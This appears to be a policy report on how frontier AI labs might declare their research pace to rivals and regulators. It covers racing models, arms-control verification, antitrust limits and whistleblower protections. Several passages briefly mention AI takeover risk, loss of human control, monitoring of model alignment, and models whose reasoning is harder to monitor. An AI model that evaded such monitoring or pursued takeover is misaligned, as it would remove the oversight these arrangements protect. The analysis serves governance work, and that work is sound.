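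If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the risk of disaster from further work exceeds the gain in profits. If A stops there, B will see it, make the same calculation and stop too. But openness doesn't prevent the firms from racing up to that point. If a small lead wins most of the customers, a year's work might raise profits by 12%, and both firms would continue at a 10% risk of disaster.

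### Slow news and fast news

Now suppose that the risk is 10%, the gain is 8%, and news of a stop takes time to arrive. If A stops, B continues until it finds out. Meanwhile, A loses ground and still faces any disaster that B causes. If A expects a long enough delay, it does better to keep going, and the same is true of B. They may still manage to stop together, but each could also keep racing indefinitely because the other does.

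When all the rates are constant, endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than

(disaster rate − own gain + loss from the rival's advance) ÷ (discount rate × own gain)

The discount rate is how much less a firm values its profits for each year it has to wait for them. Suppose B's progress costs A 4% of its profits a year and A's discount rate is 10%. The critical delay is 0.06 ÷ 0.008, or 7.5 years. For a very impatient firm with a discount rate of 100%, it is nine months. In late 2026 Anthropic's internal models were more than two months ahead of its products, so a delay of that length would not be enough to keep two labs racing on these invented figures.

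Fast news creates a different problem. The firm that stops second gains on its rival until it hears that the rival has stopped, so each wants the other to stop first and both may continue too long. However, the faster the news arrives, the less a firm gains by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh found that the average overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay in the news.

### When the firms doubt each other

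So far each firm has been sure its rival would respond sensibly. Suppose instead that A thinks B might never stop, whatever it learns, perhaps because B's leaders don't believe in the danger.

The firms can still stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows, which is easier when each learns quickly what the other has done. Or both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof, which is easier when they learn slowly. A firm that continues past the agreed date to check on its rival runs the risk of disaster until it finds out whether the rival has stopped. That risk is too great if finding out takes years, but small enough to accept if it takes weeks, so each firm waits to see the other stop and neither does.

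With the same rates as before, and a 75% chance that the rival is willing to stop, the model gives these results:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What two firms that are both willing to stop may do |
|---|---|
| More than about 6 years | Stop together on an agreed date, or race forever |
| About 4.6 to 6 years | Race forever |
| Less than about 4.6 years | Stop one after the other; the maximum chance of an endless race falls as the delay shrinks |

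More openness can therefore destroy an agreement to stop, and still more can restore it. Fudenberg and Koh show the same pattern in an example with a much higher disaster rate, where A gives B only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. The firms can no longer stop once the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, but they can again once it falls below about 0.56.

The harmful range could matter for how often firms make declarations. If every rate in the table's example were ten times as high, disaster would strike after about a year on average, and the harmful delays would run from about 5.5 to 7 months. An example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes a similar level of danger, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover during 18 months without restraint. With yearly reports, the average wait for news would be six months, which is inside the harmful range.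 Quarterly reports would shorten it to six weeks, and the chance that two willing firms would race forever would then be at most about 8%.

Openness can't make up for a severe lack of trust. With these figures, if A thinks there is less than about a 36% chance that B is willing to stop, neither firm ever stops, even if news travels instantly. A would first need a costly signal that shows B's intentions.

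### Assumptions behind the result

In the model, news of a stop is always true. It therefore describes a stop that outsiders have verified, and not a press release about a pause. Several other assumptions also matter:

- Stopping is permanent, whereas the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were temporary. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could start again, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop, but might also sustain a race beyond the usual limit.
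- Both firms know the risk. If B thinks it is 5% when A thinks it is 10%, B will continue for its 8% gain, and the news that A has stopped won't change B's mind.
- There are two firms. The limit on racing with instant news also holds for more, but Fudenberg and Koh worked out the effects of delay and doubt only for two.
- The danger ends when the firms stop.

The last assumption may be the most doubtful for AI, because a model can remain dangerous after development ends. If the risk persists, a firm continues if its gain exceeds the increase in annual risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing annual risk. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and another year of progress would raise A's annual risk from 10% to 11%. The threshold is then 0.01 ÷ 0.20, or 5%, and A continues because its gain is 8%. If the existing risk were 30% and progress still added one percentage point, the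 threshold would fall to 2.5%, so A would have even less reason to stop. A declaration that convinced A that the situation was already very dangerous could therefore prolong the race.

### Progress behind closed doors

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster threatens only while the leading firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a pause removes the danger once safety research has caught up. The firms can race at full speed or move together at the speed of safety research.

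Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. As before, a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 8%, and its rival's year at full speed lowers them by 4%. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 4% a year, while if both pace themselves they grow by 2%. If running ahead of safety research carries an annual disaster risk below 2%, pacing can't last. If the risk is above 4%, constant racing by both can't last, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. Between 2% and 4%, either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

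This assumes the firms can see each other's progress. Suppose they see only deployed models, and each firm deploys a model six months after developing it. If B secretly switches from half speed to full speed, it will be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time A notices. A can then switch to full speed too, but it will only match B's pace and never close the gap. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead B can build and the more it gains by breaking the arrangement.

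The greater the risk, the longer the lag that pacing can survive. With a discount rate of 10% and an annual risk of 2.1%, pacing fails if the lag is longer than about seven and a half months. If the risk is 3%, it can survive a lag of about eight years. At 4% or more it can survive any lag, and below 2% it fails even with no lag. Declarations of internal progress would therefore help most when the labs think the danger is barely great enough to justify restraint.

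The papers differ in what they imply for declarations because they study different kinds of news. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news that a rival has stopped can give a firm a reason to wait instead of stopping on an agreed date. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, earlier news of a rival's internal progress never makes pacing harder to sustain, because it reduces what a cheat can gain. But that model leaves out the suspicion that a rival will never stop, which is why faster news can do harm in *Racing to Ruin*. Labs would probably benefit more from regular declarations about their strongest internal models than from occasional announcements of pauses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten or eliminate the delay before rivals learn of each other's progress.

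### How people react to falling behind

Both models assume that firms are rational. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave, in an online experiment with 338 participants. Each participant played a technology company racing against one rival. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner that had chosen unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings. For a winner that had chosen unsafe development in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

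The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

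The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to take a risk next, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken a risk against a safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to take a risk next.

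Every player could see the rival's moves and progress, so the experiment didn't test whether secrecy would have made them more careful. It does suggest that learning of a rival's recklessness may provoke a developer more than learning of its lead. If Lab B declared that it had skipped safety tests, Lab A might skip its own. This is a reason to pair figures on pace with evidence about safety work, so that a rival can also see any restraint.

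### Secrets that sit beside the evidence

In the two game models, a firm that watches its rival's progress learns nothing that helps its own research, but real inspectors often learn more than they set out to. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could gain by exploiting what it learned. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

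Suppose lab A needs a 70% chance of catching lab B if B breaks an agreement, and B will accept checks only if they save A no more than two months of research. Chip counts would give A a 40% chance and reveal almost nothing about B's methods. Full access to B's records would give A a 90% chance but save it six months. If every option in between either saves A more than two months or gives it less than a 70% chance, there will be no agreement, even though both labs want one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement would always be possible if checks revealed only whether B was cheating, however great the temptation to cheat.

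They found this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but its obstruction left others unconvinced and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them as a check on Germany. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which governments could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

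The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI research. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which is slow and happens in a few large plants, with making it into a weapon, which a state can do quickly at any of many military bases. Chips resemble the large plants, while the experiments that run on them are more like the weapons work. The evidence that a lab has sped up is also in the same files as its secrets. Rivals who saw a record showing that a new way of filtering data halved the cost of training would learn what to try themselves, as well as that the lab had sped up.

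Model theft is a greater danger than the leak of a trade secret, because a thief who copies a finished model gets the benefit of all the research behind it at once. A hacker could get in through an evaluator's account, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state. States also worry that declaring the locations of their data centres would provide a list of targets, since some proposals would enforce AI agreements by threatening to sabotage data centres.

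Companies have an advantage over the governments in these cases because an independent evaluator can keep a lab's records from its rivals, and some technical checks could reveal even less. But the rival must then trust the evaluator. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree. Rivals with an informal understanding may then adopt light monitoring as a hedge, while rivals that expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish similar figures, look more like the first kind of rivals, and the United States and China look more like the second.

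### Giving rivals the internal model

One proposal from 2026 would use openness to slow the race. Once a lab used a model internally, it would have to offer that model to researchers at competing labs. A model that was good at AI research would then no longer give its owner an advantage over those labs, so the owner would have less reason to build one.

Labs care about access to each other's tools. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to GPT-5's launch. Under the proposal, a lab that was weak at coding but had excellent scientific data could use a competitor's coding model to build a better science model than the competitor could. Supporters expect labs to let others pay to develop coding ability and to invest in something else themselves. They add that no lab could easily pull far ahead, and that outsiders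 could find dangerous behaviour in internal models before an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

The effect of sharing research models depends on why labs build them. Suppose a better model costs $2 billion to develop and would give the lab a lead worth $5 billion if kept secret. If sharing it destroyed the lead and left only $1 billion in sales, the lab wouldn't build it. If the sales alone were worth $3 billion, the lab would build it anyway, and its competitors would use it to speed up too. Coding models already earn a lot, so this second outcome is a serious possibility.

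Supporters of a rule that would make labs share their models with rivals concede that it would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. More companies would then have to agree to any slowdown. If the rule covered only American labs, Chinese labs could go on automating their research without sharing anything. Regulators would also have to stop labs from offering weakened versions or charging prices that nobody would pay. A declaration of pace is a much smaller step, because it could include a model's test scores without giving rivals the model.

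### Publishing every advance

The AI Futures Project wants to go further, with labs publishing nearly all their algorithms, code and experimental results under an agreement between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that this is part of the group's plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The finished models and some of the data would stay in guarded data centres, which could send out only about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days, even using the whole connection.

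The group's main argument is that public scrutiny would improve decisions about AI. Today a regulator who wants an expert opinion on a lab's newest methods must rely largely on the lab's own staff, who have an interest in the answer. Publication would also remove much of the reward for racing, because a lab that found a better algorithm would have to share it at once. Each lab could see whether others were working on models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, so it would not need to start similar work as a precaution. Anyone could search the records for signs of cheating.

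Publication would hand the leaders' discoveries to slower competitors and to secret projects outside the agreement. The group accepts this, and counts it partly as a benefit because it wants power spread among more companies and countries. It also expects the agreement to slow the discovery of new algorithms, which would leave less to leak. Its very rough guess is that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak if labs published everything, only 20 percentage points more than if labs released just auditors' reports but let researchers come and go. It puts the figure at 14% if researchers had to stay on site without outside contact.

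Even supporters of total publication favour it less when one country would be acting alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. Publishing everything would make that copying easier. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal the algorithms anyway.

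For American rules without an international agreement, the group therefore recommends publishing only safety research. Each lab would have to devote a minimum share of its computing to such research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the results and most of the code. If a lab used this computing to make its models more capable, its competitors would share the benefit without contributing any computing of their own. But a lab might also keep its best code and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the results less useful for making its most advanced models safe.

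## Who would receive the declarations, and what does the law allow?

Lab B could reassure Lab A without publishing its figures by giving them to a government office or an auditor, who would tell A only whether B had sped up. The choice of recipient affects who will believe the declaration and how many secrets it can safely contain. It also affects whether the exchange is legal, because competition law limits what competitors like A and B may tell each other.

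### Six possible recipients

The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Recipient | Who would trust it | Secrets it could hold | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Anyone able to repeat the measurement | None | Low, if each lab decides alone to publish |
| Rival labs | The labs, if they can check the figures | Few, since the readers could use them | High |
| An industry body | Its members | Some | Moderate to high |
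| A government office | Domestic labs, perhaps; foreign rivals, hardly | Many, if the law protects them | Low, especially if the law requires the report |
| An independent auditor | The labs that agreed on it | Many, under contract | Moderate |
| An international body | Rival governments, if they help to run it | Few at first | Low, if governments do the reporting |

The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members fund it, so they may trust it more than the public or a Chinese lab would.

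In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a mutual auditor, a single organisation that would test several developers' models and have a contractual right to warn all of them when a model failed. For declarations of pace, such an auditor could also measure A and B by the same definitions, so the labs would not have to reconcile results from private tests.

In the United States, the obvious government office to receive the declarations is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IFP wants it to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year. A government office can keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, but the public then has to trust the office's conclusions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier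 models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing AI rules.

Rival governments would probably prefer to send the declarations to an international body, but AI has no equivalent yet of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The CTBTO gives every signatory the same seismic recordings, so none has to rely on another's account.

### What existing law reaches

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that covers, among other things, "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

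SB 53 already requires a regular, confidential report about internal models, but the report covers catastrophic risk rather than the pace of research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab that had doubled its research pace would need to report this only if its own assessment linked the pace to such a risk. The law may also not cover some important models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below its training-compute threshold.

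New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has rules on frameworks similar to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. IFP found that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research or would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. It also asks them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. That estimate is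 the closest any of these rules comes to a declaration of pace, but it goes to a regulator rather than to rival developers. The AI Act exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, so a lab could use a model internally for months before the Act applied to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Three bills in Congress would go further. All were still pending in August 2026, when IFP reviewed them:

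- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Commerce Department on "catastrophic risks arising from internal use of its frontier models". Developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and would have to state whether internal use was involved.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, including in ways that could "significantly compress timelines" for more capable systems.
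- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public.

The second bill comes closest to covering the pace of research. Under it, the government would learn that a model had crossed a threshold, but not how fast research was moving before or after. None of these laws or bills would require a lab to report its research pace to a rival.

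### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

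The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

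All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor because, as Stan notes, there is no date by which the auditor must finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from strict standards, but a rival has reason to ask the same thing, because a lab that picks and pays its own auditor can pick an undemanding one.

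The Accord could still help with declarations, because an auditor who checks how a lab monitors its models' capabilities during training will see much of the evidence needed to estimate the pace of research. But the auditor reports to the lab's own board, and the lab has not promised to tell rivals anything. The only channel between the companies is the regular meetings they have promised to hold to set safety standards, and competition law limits what they may say there.

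### When sharing becomes collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court first decides whether competitors made an agreement. If Lab B decides on its own to publish its loss, it has made no agreement. But competitors can agree without signing anything, and a court can infer an agreement from what they say to each other and what they do afterward.

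The court then considers what the labs agreed to do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a promise between competitors to limit output is normally illegal per se, meaning the court condemns it without examining the reasons for it. A joint pause could count as such a promise, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or sell products. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it.

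A court might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. The features that make a pause credible, such as notification and verification, would also help prove that the labs had an agreement.

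Labs can break the law without promising to slow down. ProMarket notes the US Justice Department's position that exchanging information can be a violation by itself. Suppose Lab A plans to release a model in March because it expects Lab B to release one in April. B then tells A that its own model won't be ready until September, and A decides to wait until August. Neither lab promised anything, but customers get A's model five months later. A confidence-building measure is meant to have this kind of effect. The labs would have to argue that customers gain more from the extra testing that a delay allows than they lose by waiting.

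European law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies had met for years to discuss the cleaning technology, and Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI labs would say that they were restraining a dangerous technology, not one that protected the public as the carmakers had. But the case shows that regulators can treat an agreement about the pace of technical development as a cartel even if it does not mention prices.

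On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint uses no leaked documents and treats Dario Amodei's essay on pacing as an offer and OpenAI's public response as an acceptance. The complaint also cites Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. These allegations are unproven, but a lab that publishes its pace and invites competitors to do the same gives future plaintiffs similar material.

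### How to make an exchange safer

*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, distinguishes strategic from routine information, current from historical information, and information that identifies individual companies from information that has been combined and anonymised. Sharing the second kind is safer in each case. A useful declaration of pace is strategic, current and specific to one company, because a developer wants to know what a particular rival is doing now with its most important research.

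ITIF wants the agencies to restore a safe harbour they created for health care in the 1990s and withdrew in 2023. It covered surveys that were run by a third party and used data more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute, none could account for more than 25% of any statistic, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's figures.

Those conditions would make a declaration of pace much less useful. Suppose four labs are moving at last year's speed and a fifth has doubled its own. The average is 1.2 times last year's speed, the same as if all five had sped up by 20%. If the survey weighted labs by computing power, a lab with 30% of the total would break the 25% rule. The three-month delay matters too, because models can improve a great deal in that time.

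Using a third party does not by itself make an exchange lawful. American Action Forum cites Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers and shared it among them. The Justice Department alleged that this helped the producers raise prices and cut output, and the case was settled. The legal risk depends on what the third party passes on. An auditor who tells one lab only that another's declaration is accurate reveals less than one who forwards the figures. But Felstead warns that contracts requiring one lab to pause when another fails a test can still work like a joint restraint, even if each lab signs only with the auditor.

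Results are probably safer to share than plans. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) told the agencies that safe harbours should cover AI benchmarking and evaluation, but that sharing future plans for innovation should remain "highly suspect". a16z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in stopping the largest labs from coordinating, but the distinction fits the ITIF tests. B could report last quarter's benchmark scores more safely than the date of its next training run.

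The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety in the replacement. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs, even about security. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes already offer some protection.

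One route is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption but welcomed this kind of guidance. Two labs could submit the exact form they intended to exchange and specify who would receive it and after what delay. But a favourable letter would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing.

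### A proposed exemption

Congress could give firmer protection. In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information about listed AI risks, including AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to weapons, theft by a hostile state, damage to infrastructure or loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay development if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Exchanging information alone would not require notice.

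The protection has limits that matter for declarations:

- The companies must act in good faith, with no more than "an insubstantial part" of the exchange serving any other purpose, and must prove this if someone sues.
- A recipient must use the information only for security and have internal controls to keep it from other uses.
- The exemption for sharing information does not cover prices or costs, so a lab's spending on computing might fall outside it.
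- The government can still seek an injunction if it shows that the arrangement would probably increase the overall risk.

A lab that read a rival's declaration and then changed its own release date would have trouble proving that it had used the figures only for security. Labs could reduce this problem by sending the declarations only to safety staff who have no say over products, but those staff could do little to slow the race.

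The administration has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the task force that met the labs in December. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. An exemption limited to declarations would be much narrower.

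A reporting law would solve the problem more simply. Felstead points out that companies obeying a pause required by statute are not conspiring with their competitors, and the same reasoning applies to a legal duty to report. If Congress required every large lab to report its pace to CAISI, the labs would not need to agree on anything. Congress would still have to decide how much of each lab's report CAISI could share with its rivals.

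### What governments could tell each other

Competition law does not stop the United States and China from exchanging information about their labs. But each government can declare only what it knows, and private companies do most of the frontier research in both countries.

No federal law requires American labs to report their research pace, so the federal government relies on intelligence, testing and what companies volunteer. It could credibly describe its own military and scientific projects and say which companies had reported to it, but it could not credibly promise that no American lab had doubled its pace. California's emergency office receives more regular reports on internal risk than the federal government is entitled to.

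Beijing has stronger legal powers to demand answers from companies, but its routine filings leave a similar gap because China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt research that a company keeps internal. A Chinese declaration would also be harder for outsiders to test, because Chinese companies face less scrutiny from lawsuits, journalists and outspoken employees than American labs do.

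American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The November declaration concerned each government's own conduct, so neither had to vouch for a company. In August 2026 IFP urged Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. The political climate was poor, since both governments had dismissed the American labs' calls for a slowdown.

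Other Chinese statements show more concern about self-improving AI. In March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That December, 17 Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that included greater transparency. China's official safety framework also discusses loss of control. But the scientists did not speak for the Chinese government, and the companies did not promise to disclose their research pace. The government has put more diplomatic effort into widening access to AI and into a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in July 2025.

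The governments could start by declaring their reporting rules rather than the pace of research. Each could require its large labs to report their pace to a national office, then tell the other government which companies the rule covered and what they had to report. The other government could read the law and check whether a well-known lab was missing from the list. Later, each office might share a broad range for the pace of its fastest lab without naming the lab. The foreign government would still have to decide whether the office was honest, as Western governments had to with the Soviet biological declarations.

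### People inside the labs

An outside recipient depends on people inside the lab who can check the figures. METR's evaluators have already worked inside Anthropic, and IFP wants CAISI to place government staff in the labs too, where they could follow major research projects and internal deployments.

Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Evaluators in an AI lab would need shorter terms, because they could become friendly with the staff in months and a lab's methods change quickly. They would also need their own access to records. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives even though federal examiners worked in its offices. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had stopped including some of the trading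 unit's results in its routine reports to the examiners.

Employees can find out what evaluators miss, but they take a personal risk if they report it. Suppose each person who knows that a declaration is false has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, that figure rises to 95%. If only five people know, the same protection raises it from 5% to 14%. A false declaration is therefore more likely to be reported if many researchers see both the final figures and the raw data, because they can then notice when the two don't match.

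Current protections might not cover an employee who reports a false declaration. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking that law, but its main provisions cover only staff responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. A pretraining researcher who noticed a false loss figure might not qualify. A false voluntary declaration also might not break any law, but SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its published framework. A lab could make its declarations more credible by committing to their accuracy in that framework, since a false figure could then be a violation that staff could report.

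American securities law may help in the meantime. It protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors, and lets the commission pay them 10 to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. This gives staff a reason to report a lab that exaggerates its pace before a share sale. The law is less useful against a lab that misleads only its rivals.

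An employee who reported directly to a rival would also risk being sued for revealing trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity to employees who confidentially report suspected crimes to a government official or a lawyer, but not to those who report them to a competitor. An agreement between labs would therefore need to name someone who could lawfully receive staff reports, and the labs would have to promise in their employment contracts not to punish anyone who reported to that recipient.
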